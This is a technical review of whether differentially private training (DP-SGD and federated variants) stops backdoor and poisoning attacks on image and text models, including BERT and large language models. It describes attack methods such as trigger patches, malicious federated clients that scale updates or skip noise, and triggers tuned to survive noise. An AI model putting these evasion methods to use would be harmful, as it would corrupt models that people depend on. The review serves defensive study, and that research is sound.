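# Differential privacy as a defense against backdoors in central and federated training

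## Backdoors, differential privacy and federated learning

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model behaves normally until an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and then it gives the output the attacker chose. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that the result of a computation depends very little on any one record in the data. Training methods that satisfy DP limit how much each record can contribute and add random noise. A backdoor planted through training data depends on the attacker's records, so researchers have asked whether these limits and noise would keep it out.

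*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) uses a typical test case. The attacker picks two classes of images, such as cats and dogs. On half of the cat images in the training data, the attacker pastes a 4×4-pixel patch in the bottom right corner and changes the label to "dog". The other half are unchanged, so the model still learns what a cat looks like. The defender does not know which images carry the patch, and hopes that noise during training will stop the model from linking the patch to the label "dog" while still letting it learn to recognize cats.

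Without a defense, the attack works almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the backdoored model of Razmi and colleagues classified 91.24% of ordinary test images correctly and assigned 98.1% of patched ones to the attacker's class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the figures were 98.92% and 100%.

The two standard measures in this field are clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test inputs without the trigger. ASR is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. A defender wants high clean accuracy and low ASR, and has to check both because a model that had learned nothing would also have a low ASR. Even a model with no backdoor will normally have an ASR above zero, because it will sometimes make the error the attacker wants, such as classifying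 a cat with a trigger patch as a dog. This base rate matters for the calculations later on.

Corner patches go back to *BadNets* (Gu et al., 2017), which tested both a small pattern and a single bright pixel on MNIST. The paper also explains how one model can score well on both measures. It describes two copies of a network, one trained on the true labels and one on the attacker's, and a third network that detects the trigger and decides which copy's answer to pass on. A single ordinary network can learn to do the work of all three.

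Some backdoors work on unedited inputs, so the trigger need not be a patch. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes image classifiers that label purple cars as birds, and word predictors that complete certain sentences with a word the attacker chose.

Backdoors are a form of data poisoning, the general name for attacks that corrupt training data. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) separates them from attacks that act on the training data alone, some of which are untargeted and degrade the model across a wide range of inputs, while others target particular inputs or people. In a backdoor attack, the attacker acts once during training to plant the backdoor and again at test time to trigger it. A defender can see untargeted poisoning as a drop in accuracy on a clean test set, but a successful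 backdoor leaves that accuracy about the same.

### The privacy guarantee and DP-SGD

Private training is random, so the same dataset can yield many different models. Differential privacy compares the probabilities of those models under two datasets that differ in one record. In the form used by Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, two datasets D and D′ are adjacent if one contains a record that the other lacks and they are otherwise identical. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

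Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 1, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7, apart from the small allowance δ. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, note that people usually keep ε below 1 when publishing simple statistics but accept values up to 10 in deep learning. They also note that δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

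The usual way to train a neural network under this definition is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent repeatedly takes a batch of training records, works out the direction in which the model's parameters θ should move to reduce the error on each (the gradient), and steps along the average. DP-SGD changes what happens between the gradients and the step:

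1. For each record xᵢ in a random batch, compute its own gradient, gᵢ = ∇ℓ(θₜ, xᵢ), where ℓ is the model's error.
2. Clip it, so that its length is at most C: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C).
3. Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise and divide by the expected batch size L: g̃ = (1/L) · (Σᵢ ḡᵢ + N(0, z²C²I)).
4. Update the parameters with learning rate η: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · g̃.

C is the clipping bound and z is the noise multiplier. Clipping prevents any one record from shifting the sum by more than C, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of zC. If a poisoned image has an unusually large gradient, step 2 clips it to C, and step 3 adds noise that can obscure its remaining influence.

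A separate calculation gives the privacy budget, ε, by adding up the privacy loss over all the training steps. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 1% of the data in each batch, z = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps. Their accounting method gives an ε of about 1.26, while the best general theorem available before it gives about 9.34 for the same training run. ε is an upper limit on a record's influence, and its value depends partly on how tight the proof is. A backdoor would fare the same whichever value was reported, because the training is identical.

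Besides DP-SGD, private training methods used as backdoor defenses include PATE, which takes noisy votes among several models, and label DP, which protects only the labels.

### Federated rounds, and whose data the noise protects

So far the defender has held all the data. In federated learning the data stay with the participants, or clients, which may be phones or hospitals, and a central server only coordinates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe one round as follows. The server picks m of the n clients at random and sends them the current model Gₜ. Each client i trains it further on its own data, obtains a local model Lᵢ, and sends back the difference Lᵢ − Gₜ, its client update. The server then averages:

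Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + (η/n) · Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Gₜ),

where η is now the server's learning rate. When η = n/m, the new model is simply the mean of the local ones.

In federated learning, the server never sees the training data. If the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, the server doesn't see individual updates either. A malicious client therefore has much more freedom than someone who adds poisoned images to a dataset. It can train however it likes and scale up its update so that the backdoor survives averaging. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a single attacker selected in one round brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task.

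In federated learning, a single record is no longer the obvious thing to protect. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) trained next-word predictors like those in phone keyboards, where one person may contribute thousands of examples. They therefore defined two datasets as adjacent if one can be formed from the other by adding or removing all of one user's examples. To meet that definition, they clipped each user's whole update, averaged the clipped updates and added noise to the average. This gives client-level protection, rather than the record-level protection of ordinary DP-SGD.

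A record-level guarantee also implies a guarantee for each client, but a much weaker one. Ponomareva and colleagues work through a case with at most 20 examples per user, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example. The implied guarantee for a whole user has ε = 40, which lets one user's data change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e⁴⁰ and is worthless in practice.

The defense also depends on who adds the noise. In central DP, the server adds it to the combined updates. Weak DP does much the same, but with too little noise for a useful privacy guarantee. In local DP, each client adds its own noise. In *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), clients run DP-SGD on their own devices, which protects honest clients' records from a curious server. However, an attacker who controls a device can skip the noise, which leaves a gap in the defense against backdoors. The attacker can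 also skip clipping if the client does it, as in the published algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, so the server has to enforce clipping for it to constrain malicious clients.

### From privacy to robustness

If no single record can change the trained model much, then a few poisoned records cannot either. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a bound. If an attacker adds k records to a clean dataset one at a time, each addition produces an adjacent dataset and so, leaving δ aside, can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. After k additions the factor is at most e^(kε), a property known as group privacy.

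Ma and colleagues state their theorem for a general attack cost. Taking the cost to be minus the attack success rate gives the version that matters here:

expected ASR with k poisoned records ≤ e^(kε) × expected ASR with none.

The right-hand ASR is the base rate, which is how often a model trained on clean data with the same private method happens to give triggered inputs the attacker's label. If the base rate is 1% and ε = 1, one poisoned record can raise the expected ASR to at most 2.7%, two to 7.4%, three to about 20% and four to about 55%. For five, the formula gives 148%, so it no longer limits the ASR. Including δ changes little at this scale; with δ = 10⁻⁵ and three records, it adds about 0.01 percentage points.

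Solving the same formula for the number of records gives the minimum an attacker must control. Going from 1% to 90% takes at least ln(90)/ε records, rounded up, which is 5 at ε = 1 and 45 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 8, the theorem does not rule out an attack with a single record.

The count k depends on what the attacker does. Pasting a patch on an existing image and relabeling it removes one record and adds another, so under the add-or-remove definition it counts as two steps in the chain. Three altered images then have a factor of e⁶, about 400, and the 20% cap no longer applies to them. Under client-level protection, k instead counts malicious clients, however many bad examples each one holds, but the privacy budgets in use are often too large for this to help. McMahan and colleagues matched the accuracy of non-private training on 763,430 users at ε = 4.6, using roughly 60 times the computation.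 The factor e^4.6 is about 100, so with a 1% base rate there is no effective cap even for a single malicious client. They calculated that 100 million users would bring ε down to 1.2, which would lower the cap for one client to about 3%.

The bound covers every possible trigger because it applies to any property of the trained model, including its behavior on patched images. But it is an average over the randomness of training, so an individual run can be worse. A defender who does not know the trigger also cannot measure the base rate, which limits the bound's use as a guarantee for a particular deployment.

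Later proofs are tighter. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) traces a line of work from Ma and colleagues through a federated version to *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena and colleagues, 2026). Saxena and colleagues replace the single pair (ε, δ) with the whole curve of valid pairs and treat additions and removals separately, which gives stronger certificates for DP-SGD than earlier accounting. They also certify that a prediction stays the same when the attacker changes both the training set and the test image, which is more demanding than a low ASR. This requires adding noise to the test image too, and training many models to estimate the probabilities. The permitted change to the test image can be very small. In one of their MNIST experiments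 it has a Euclidean length of 0.2, whereas changing one pixel from black (0) to white (1) has a length of 1. A certificate of that size would not cover even the single-pixel trigger from *BadNets*.

Real attacks also tend to use far more than a few records. Altering half of one CIFAR-10 class means altering 2,500 images, and keeping the expected ASR under 90% by the group-privacy bound would then require ε below 0.001. Attacks on language models can use fewer poisoned items, but still too many for the bound to be useful. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents reliably planted a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 did not. Even if each document counts as one added record, the bound would require ε below about 0.02 for 250 documents.

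An attack can still fail when the bound is vacuous. Ma and colleagues built attacks against two older kinds of private learner. The attacks worked once they could alter enough records, but they fell short of what the theory allowed, and Ma and colleagues suspected that privacy protects better in practice than the proof can show. For attacks that alter more than a few records, then, the theorem does not settle whether noise stops the backdoor or does nothing. Experiments are needed to find out, and to measure how much the noise reduces accuracy.

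## How much of a backdoor survives clipping and noise

DP-SGD weakens a backdoor in two ways. Clipping caps the norm of each poisoned sample's gradient at C, and the added noise masks any combined contribution from those samples that is much smaller than zC, the noise's standard deviation in any one direction. Adding more poisoned samples doesn't raise the cap on each one, but their combined contribution can grow too large for the noise to mask.

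Backdoor samples build up such a sum easily because they share a trigger. In the cat-and-dog example, every poisoned cat has the same patch and the same wrong label, so each gradient has a component that strengthens the link from the patch to "dog". These components point the same way and add up, while the noise partly cancels because it is independent from step to step. Other records do not reinforce the gradient of a single odd record, such as one mislabeled photograph, in this way.

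Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared attacks that use one poisoned record with attacks that use several. The attacks had no trigger and aimed to make a logistic regression model misclassify one chosen test record. The model sorted shoppers into 100 groups by their purchases. Against a single poisoned record, clipping alone (C = 0.1) cut the attack's success rate from 46.58% to 9.33%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. When the attacker could use several records, no clipping bound brought the success rate below 94.67%, though tighter clipping raised the average number of records the attacker needed from 1.08 to 5.43. Noise with z = 0.4 lowered the success rate to 7.14%, but the model lost about three-quarters of its accuracy.

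### The pull of a shared trigger

The CIFAR-10 experiments of Razmi and colleagues used 50,000 images, 2,500 of them patched, in batches of 512 for 50 passes through the data, with a noise multiplier of z = 5.6 in some tests. Each batch contains about 26 patched images on average. If their clipped gradients all have the maximum length C and point in the same direction, their combined pull is 26C. This is 4.6 times the noise's standard deviation of 5.6C in that direction, so the pull stands out in a single step. With 500 patched images, each batch contains about five, and their pull of about 5C is slightly smaller than the noise.

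Over many steps, even the smaller attack can win. An aligned pull goes the same way every time, so T steps make it T times as large. Independent noise grows only like the square root of T. For k poisoned images, then,

largest pull / noise = (kq · T · C) / (zC · √T) = kq√T / z.

Fifty passes at this batch size take about 4,900 steps, and √4,900 is 70.

| Poisoned images (k) | Average number per batch | Largest pull ÷ noise, one step | Largest pull ÷ noise, 4,900 steps |
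|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.015 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 5.1 | 0.91 | 64 |
| 2,500 | 25.6 | 4.6 | 320 |

*Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) provides the formal basis for this calculation. The paper treats the effect of k added records on one step as a shift of B times the clipping bound C, where B is the random number of those records in the batch, against noise with standard deviation zC. Its theorem shows that the effect of k records on training can't be more detectable than this. The effect reaches that limit in an artificial case with a single parameter, where the k records all push the parameter in the same direction and the other records have zero gradient. The limit also translates the ratios in the table into bounds on ASR. With the settings above and a normal approximation, eight added images could raise an expected ASR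 of 1% to at most about 10%, and 24 could raise it to almost 80%.

The factor of √T disappears if the defender holds the privacy budget fixed as training gets longer. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, note that the noise variance must then grow in proportion to T, so z grows like √T and cancels the factor. The budget in effect fixes the ratio for one record, and k aligned records multiply that ratio by k. The settings in the table give an ε of roughly 0.45 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is strict for deep learning. At those settings, one image reaches only 0.13 times the noise, but five hundred aligned images can reach 64 times. A model can therefore learn a trigger that hundreds of records share even when each record is well protected.

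### Why the real pull is smaller

These ratios are upper limits, and the results of real attacks are well below them. Razmi and colleagues found that DP-SGD at ε = 1, a looser privacy budget than the one in the table, almost completely blocked an attack that used 500 patched images.

Part of the gap arises because the gradients of patched images don't point entirely toward the trigger. The gradient of a patched cat image depends on the cat and the background as well as the patch, and clipping scales down the whole gradient. The patch's contribution is therefore only a fraction of the clipping limit C. If that fraction is one-fifth, 26 patched images together push the model toward the trigger with a strength of about 5C, about as much as five perfectly aligned images would.

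The unpatched half of the cats also contributes about 26 images to each batch, and these partly counteract the patched ones. A patched cat trains the model to link both cat features and the patch with "dog", while a clean cat trains it to link cat features with "cat". The effects on cat features largely cancel, but a clean cat has no patch and so does little to weaken the link from patch to "dog". With only 500 patched cats, 4,500 clean ones remain, or about 46 per batch against five. The model then learns a strong link from cat features to "cat", which the patch has to outweigh.

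Poisoned examples also influence training less as the model learns the trigger. Hong and colleagues retrained a clothing classifier after adding images with a white square in one corner and the label "coat", equal to 1% of the training set. At first the poisoned gradients were much longer than the clean ones. After 20 passes they were only a tiny fraction as long, because the model already gave the poisoned images the attacker's label and had little error left to correct. This helps a defender little, since the gradients shrink only once the attack is working. If noise later weakens the model's response to the trigger, the error on the poisoned images rises and their gradients grow again.

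The clean gradients also shrink, but DP-SGD keeps adding the same amount of noise. Hong and colleagues say this is why noise strong enough to stop several poisoned records reduced accuracy so much. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous pass, which would give up the formal privacy guarantee.

### Rare patterns and repeated patterns

Recent theory supports the idea that frequency decides what gets through the noise. Xu and Chen analyze a small image network with two layers, trained on inputs that each contain one informative pattern and one patch of random clutter. They prove an upper limit on the test error for each pattern. The part of that limit due to privacy noise is proportional to

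m / (Λ · γ · F),

where m is the number of filters per class, γ is the share of training samples with the pattern, and F is the strength of the pattern divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Λ is a clipping factor, equal to C divided by the typical size of an input. For DP-SGD with batches of B samples, the noise in the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of zC/B. Substituting this cancels C and turns Λ · γ · F into kq/z times the fraction of the input that the pattern makes up. So the theory arrives at the same one-step ratio as the calculation above, with a reduction for imperfect alignment. A pattern twice as common has half the privacy error.

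Xu and Chen also find that increasing noise does little harm to accuracy up to a point, after which accuracy drops sharply. If triggers behave the same way, a small change in settings could determine whether a backdoor works.

A detail that occurs in only one record is the other extreme. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model memorizes such a detail over many steps. Each step adds a gain proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training samples, and the gains shrink as the model becomes more confident in the sample's label. Clipping scales down every gain, while noise disturbs the match between the model's weights and the detail. For a trigger in k records, the gains should add up to something closer to k/n, though the paper does not study that case.

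Measurements on language models show that repetition helps a pattern survive DP training but does not guarantee it. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model of about a billion parameters, pretrained with DP at ε = 2. Its developers gave it the first 50 tokens of roughly a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorized text, while every Gemma model trained without DP had memorized some. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) varied how often a fact appeared in the training data. A DP-trained model learned a fact only after it had recurred several times, and under stricter privacy budgets it did not learn the fact even at the highest frequencies tested. A trigger phrase repeated word for word is probably easier to learn than a fact, because its gradients should be better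 aligned.

More noise may not always reduce learning, either. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) analyzes a network in which ordinary gradient descent hardly learns the useful pattern because the neurons start out almost inactive. Moderate noise pushes them past their activation threshold, and the network then learns the pattern. None of these works involved planting a backdoor, but a trigger is also a consistent pattern, so a defender can't assume that every increase in noise weakens the backdoor.

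### Suppression that does not come from the noise

Clipping alone can block some attacks. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, trained models with and without a few poisoned images, tested how reliably an observer could tell the two groups apart, and calculated the smallest ε consistent with the result. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, they used clipping but no noise, so the true ε was infinite. Models poisoned with the usual corner-patch attack were so hard to tell from clean ones that the calculated ε was only 0.11. The researchers then designed an attack for clipped training that repeats one artificial input pointing in the direction where the training data vary least. Clean data rarely move the model in that direction, so even a clipped gradient has a detectable effect. Training that resists an ordinary patch may therefore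 still be vulnerable to an attacker who plans for clipping.

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, go further and attribute the robustness of DP-SGD to clipping rather than privacy. They added five mislabeled copies of one target image to MNIST data and scored the damage to that image, with 1 for an undefended model and 0 for a perfect defense. A private method that perturbs the training objective and does not clip had a median score of 9.23 at ε = 2 and 27.28 at ε = 0.5, so the score worsened as privacy got stronger. Clipping without noise had a median of 0.24 at a clipping norm of C = 0.2, but 1.95 at C = 0.1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the private method, because the score also counts the ordinary errors that noise causes, and accuracy fell from 100% to 91.4% at ε = 0.5. Still, the results show that a formal privacy guarantee alone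 is not enough to protect a target.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) separate the effects of clipping and noise on backdoors most clearly, in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*. They put the trigger phrase "differential privacy" in front of a small number of training texts and tested clipping alone, noise alone and both together. Their attack success rates (ASR) subtract the base rate. On DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, they poisoned 500 of 560,000 texts. With clipping alone, the attack on the language model BERT had an ASR of 99.4% at a clipping bound of C = 10⁻⁴ and about zero at C = 10⁻⁵, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. On TREC, a much smaller set of questions, clipping alone left the ASR at 95% until it was tight enough to cut accuracy to 62%.

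Clipping and noise can also do more together than either does alone. On DBPedia, clipping at C = 10⁻³ alone left an ASR of 99.4% and noise at z = 0.005 alone left 99.2%, but combining them reduced it to 44.5% with no loss of accuracy. The signal-to-noise calculation does not explain this, because a single clipped gradient can have a length of C, which is 200 times the noise in its direction. Across BERT's roughly 109 million parameters, however, the noise has a total length of about 50C. This may have slowed learning in general and affected the trigger more than the task.

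A lower attack success rate (ASR) after tighter clipping may simply mean that the model has not moved far enough to learn the trigger. When nearly every gradient is longer than the clipping threshold C, clipping shortens them to the same length. In plain gradient descent, cutting C tenfold then makes every step ten times smaller, as cutting the learning rate tenfold would. The noise shrinks by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not change.

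But slow training does not always help the defender. When Razmi and colleagues held the noise at z = 5.6 and varied C, the ASR followed a different pattern at a learning rate of 0.01 than at 0.1. They suspect that a small learning rate, tight clipping and high noise together can keep a model from learning ordinary images while it still learns the repetitive, striking patch.

Early stopping is another complication because, if a model learns the task before the trigger, stopping at the right moment leaves the backdoor out with or without noise. Xu and colleagues ended training when the model had stopped improving for a few passes, and private training needed about three times as many passes as ordinary training.

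To find out what the noise contributes, a defender needs three comparison models trained on the same poisoned data: one with the same clipping but no noise, one with ordinary training at a lower learning rate, and one with ordinary training that stops when it reaches the private model's clean accuracy. If any of them has an attack success rate as low as the private model's at the same clean accuracy, the defender could have had the same protection without the noise.

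## Training a central model with DP-SGD

A defender who holds all the training data has five main settings to choose before running DP-SGD: the noise multiplier z, the clipping bound C, the optimizer, the learning rate, and how much of the network to train. The noise multiplier, batch size and number of steps determine the privacy budget ε. All five settings can affect the attack success rate (ASR), so two models with the same ε can differ a lot in how well they resist a backdoor.

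Razmi and colleagues varied these settings against their corner-patch attack on half of one class. For the MNIST digits, they trained a small network with two convolutional layers from scratch. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, they used ResNet-50, a standard image network that had already learned general visual features from the much larger ImageNet collection. They kept this network fixed and trained only a two-layer classification head on its output. They did not use data augmentation (random changes to the training images), because it weakens backdoor attacks by itself. The two datasets gave similar results. The results below are for CIFAR-10, where the undefended model had a clean accuracy of 91.24% and an ASR of 98.1%.

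### Noise, clipping and step size

Razmi and colleagues first held C at 1.2 and raised the noise under three optimizers: plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, plain SGD at 0.01, and RMSProp, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. In general, more noise lowered both the ASR and clean accuracy. The tradeoff depended on the optimizer, with plain SGD giving more resistance than RMSProp but losing slightly more accuracy. ε alone is therefore not a reliable measure of the defense's strength, because changing the optimizer does not change ε.

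Tighter clipping is not always safer. With the noise multiplier at 5.6, neither accuracy nor attack success rate consistently rose or fell as the clipping norm C changed. Hong and colleagues explain that a very small C destroys information in the gradients, because it cuts long and short ones to the same length, while a large C keeps that information but adds more noise. The best value lies in between. Under plain SGD, the best value also depends on the learning rate, because tight clipping shortens the steps, so a defender has to tune the two together. RMSProp rescales its own steps, which removes much of this dependence.

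Combining small steps, heavy noise and tight clipping seemed to preserve the model's response to the trigger while ruining its accuracy on ordinary images. Razmi and colleagues attribute this to the striking patch, but the model may not have learned the trigger at all. Their ASR does not subtract the base rate, so a barely trained model that calls most pictures "dog" would also score high. Comparing predictions for patched and unpatched cats would separate the two explanations. Either way, a defender can't assume that settings harsh enough to ruin accuracy also remove the backdoor.

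Razmi and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who knows nothing about the attack will struggle to find the best C. For their own comparisons, they picked settings that gave high accuracy and low ASR, which only someone who has the trigger can measure. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) used DP-SGD as a baseline and also describes it as sensitive to its hyperparameters. A defender could plant their own trigger and tune against it, but settings that stop one trigger may not stop another.

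### Training a head or the whole network

DP-SGD's most favorable result in the study comes from a weaker attack, which put the patch on 10% of the class, or 500 of the 50,000 images. Razmi and colleagues looked for the largest ε that kept the ASR at or below 1%, and found ε = 2. At this setting, the model had a clean accuracy of 88.67%, about 2.6 points below the undefended model, and training took 140 seconds.

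The noise alone probably doesn't explain this result. With batches of 512 and 50 passes, ε = 2 needs a noise multiplier of very roughly 1.5 to 2. If the gradients from 500 patched images were perfectly aligned, they could still have about three times the effect of that noise in a single step. The 4,500 unpatched images of the same class help the defender, and so does the frozen network. Its features were learned from ImageNet and cannot adapt to the patch, so the head has to learn the trigger from the patch's effect on those features. That effect is enough for a 98.1% ASR in ordinary training with 2,500 patched images, but the rest of the picture affects the same features.

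Freezing most of the network also reduces the total noise. DP-SGD adds noise to every trainable parameter, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trainable parameters, while clipping limits each gradient's length to C regardless of the network's size. The head has about 527,000 parameters. ResNet-18, a smaller network that researchers often train on CIFAR-10 from scratch, has about 11 million, so training all of it at the same z and C would add a noise vector about 4.6 times as long.

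Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, trained ResNet-18 from scratch with DP-SGD as a baseline for their own defense. They used a noise multiplier of only 0.1. Even so, average clean accuracy over seven attacks fell from 94.41% to 70.74%, and most of the backdoors survived:

| Trigger | Poisoned images | ASR, no defense | ASR, DP-SGD |
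|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 checkerboard patch | 500 | 100% | 99.90% |
| 2×2 checkerboard patch | 500 | 100% | 99.69% |
| 2×2 random patch | 500 | 98.54% | 4.13% |
| Four corner patches, correct labels | 500 | 88.64% | 99.40% |
| Faint Hello Kitty overlay | 2,500 | 98.47% | 67.93% |
| Faint random overlay | 2,500 | 100% | 99.92% |
| Slight warping of the image | 2,500 | 95.04% | 57.60% |

The 3×3 patch attack used as many images as the attack that Razmi and colleagues stopped at ε = 2, but it succeeded 99.90% of the time. The two experiments differ in their noise, network and trigger, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of freezing alone. Still, the defender who trained from scratch had already lost 24 points of accuracy without stopping the attack, and more noise would lower accuracy further. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy under DP-SGD fell from 76.65% to 24.47%, and the 3×3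 patch still had an ASR of 99.87%. Gao and colleagues' defense, which trains on deliberately distorted images, did better than DP-SGD on both measures on CIFAR-10, averaging 81.60% accuracy with an ASR of 2.44%.

Training from scratch can work, since Razmi and colleagues did it on MNIST with results much like those for the frozen network. But MNIST is an easy dataset, and their network for it was tiny. For anything harder, the practical choice is to start from a pretrained model.

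Hong and colleagues tested another version of that choice, against a targeted attack with no trigger. They trained a model normally on clean shopping records, then continued with DP-SGD on data that included poison. A single poisoned record succeeded 17.81% of the time, compared with 46.58% when the second stage used ordinary training. When the attacker could use several records, the success rate was 61.64%, compared with 100% with ordinary training. Both versions assume that the starting model is clean. The privacy guarantee covers only the data in the private stage, so it does not protect against a backdoor already in the pretrained weights.

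### More poison and better triggers

Razmi and colleagues also fixed ε at 1 and varied the share of the class that carried the patch. Up to a share of about 10%, DP-SGD blocked the attack almost completely, with an accuracy loss of about 10%. At larger shares the ASR climbed while accuracy hardly changed, so a defender watching accuracy would not have noticed the increase. They consider the smaller attacks more realistic because an attacker wants to avoid notice. That is reasonable for a dataset that somebody inspects, but if the data is scraped from the web, an attacker may be able to supply a large share of a class without anyone looking.

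The choice of trigger matters as much as the number of poisoned images. Gao and colleagues tested two 2×2 patches on the same number of images, yet under DP-SGD one had an ASR of 99.69% and the other 4.13%. An attacker who suspects that the defender uses DP-SGD can train their own models with it, try a dozen triggers, and poison the data with one that still works.

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested DP-SGD against a targeted attack with no trigger. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10. DP-SGD at a noise level of 0.05 cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 1%, but accuracy fell from 92.08% to 81.62%. When the attacker designed the poison with DP-SGD in mind, the attack succeeded 40% of the time.

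They also tested augmentation against an actual patch backdoor. CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one training image onto another and mixes their labels. With the patch on 10% of the images in the target class, it lowered the ASR from 57% to 23% and raised accuracy from 94% to 95%. The best DP-SGD results show a stronger defense, but CutMix doesn't reduce accuracy, so a defender should probably use it before considering noise.

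### The dispute over what does the work

Razmi and colleagues wrote partly in response to two earlier papers that seemed to count against DP-SGD. They say Hong and colleagues found some protection against certain poisoning attacks but nothing promising against inserted backdoors. That summary goes beyond the experiments, which never tested DP-SGD against a backdoor. Hong and colleagues tested it on flipped labels and on targeted attacks without triggers. They inserted a backdoor, the white square labeled "coat", only to study its gradients under ordinary training.

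The gradient study gives a reason for pessimism. By the end of retraining, the cosine similarity between poisoned and clean gradients was close to zero, so they pointed in unrelated directions. The model had learned the white square with little change to what it had already learned about clothes, so the clean data did little to undo it. The effect of a mislabeled coat with no trigger is easier to correct, because correctly labeled coats produce gradients in the opposite direction.

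Oprea and Jagielski, who credit clipping rather than privacy for the robustness of DP-SGD, raise a more direct challenge. They object that the group-privacy theorem of Ma and colleagues compares a private model trained on poisoned data with a private model trained on clean data. Someone deciding whether to use DP needs to know how the private model compares with an ordinary one. On MNIST at ε = 1, they found that the digits easiest to poison were mostly the ones that private models misclassified anyway, with a correlation of −0.83 between how badly poisoning damaged a digit's classification and how often a private model classified that digit correctly.

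Their case for clipping is modest. Clipping without noise beat ordinary training in only 45% to 60% of cases at the three more useful values of C they tried. They also acknowledge that noise might affect large networks in ways their logistic regression models could not show. They don't advise against DP-SGD where a project needs privacy anyway, since any robustness is then an added benefit.

Razmi and colleagues confirm part of this argument. Clipping, learning rate and optimizer all changed the outcome, and they think differences in these settings explain why earlier studies disagreed. But they dispute the claim that the noise contributes nothing, because with C fixed, the ASR fell as noise increased. They conclude that DP-SGD gives good resistance at a fairly high accuracy.

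The two sets of results are compatible. Oprea and Jagielski tested a private method without clipping on an attack without a trigger, whereas Razmi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on neural networks with a real trigger. The second setup is much closer to what a defender would run, so its finding that noise lowers ASR should count for more here. But accuracy also fell, and the experiment doesn't show whether noise lowers ASR more than a simpler method that loses the same amount of accuracy.

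### Text classifiers

Xu and colleagues come closer to settling the question, because they tested noise without clipping against actual trigger phrases. On the encyclopedia entries of DBPedia, raising the noise multiplier from 0.005 to 0.01 cut the ASR on the language model BERT from 99.2% to zero, with accuracy unchanged at 99.1%. On IMDb, a set of film reviews, the same change cut the ASR from 90.8% to 4.3%, and accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.4%. So clipping can't be the only source of protection. The defense is also sensitive to the noise level, since half as much noise gave almost no protection.

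Xu and colleagues ran nine backdoor attacks, using three models on three datasets, with poison in less than 0.5% of the training texts. In six of the nine, at least one setting brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 5% while reducing accuracy by less than 5%. The attacks were hardest to defend against on TREC, a small dataset of questions. With a noise multiplier of 0.1, BERT's accuracy on TREC fell from 95.8% to 87.2%, and the ASR was still 80.2%. Adding tight clipping to that noise lowered the ASR to 30.8% at about the same accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that text length is responsible. TREC questions average 11 words, so a two-word trigger makes up a large part of a typical question, while film reviews average 292 words.

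These results depend on a trigger that the attacker chose without looking at the model. In a second experiment the attacker used a trained model's gradients to search for three words that did the most damage. For a convolutional network on DBPedia this produced the string ".638, rijksmonument, backlots". The comparison with the ordinary phrase, at the same settings, is stark:

| Defense | ASR, ordinary phrase | ASR, gradient-chosen words | Accuracy |
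|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping only, C = 10⁻⁵ | 0.2% | 98.6% | 98.5–98.7% |
| Noise only, z = 0.005 | 0.2% | 68.9% | 97.5% |
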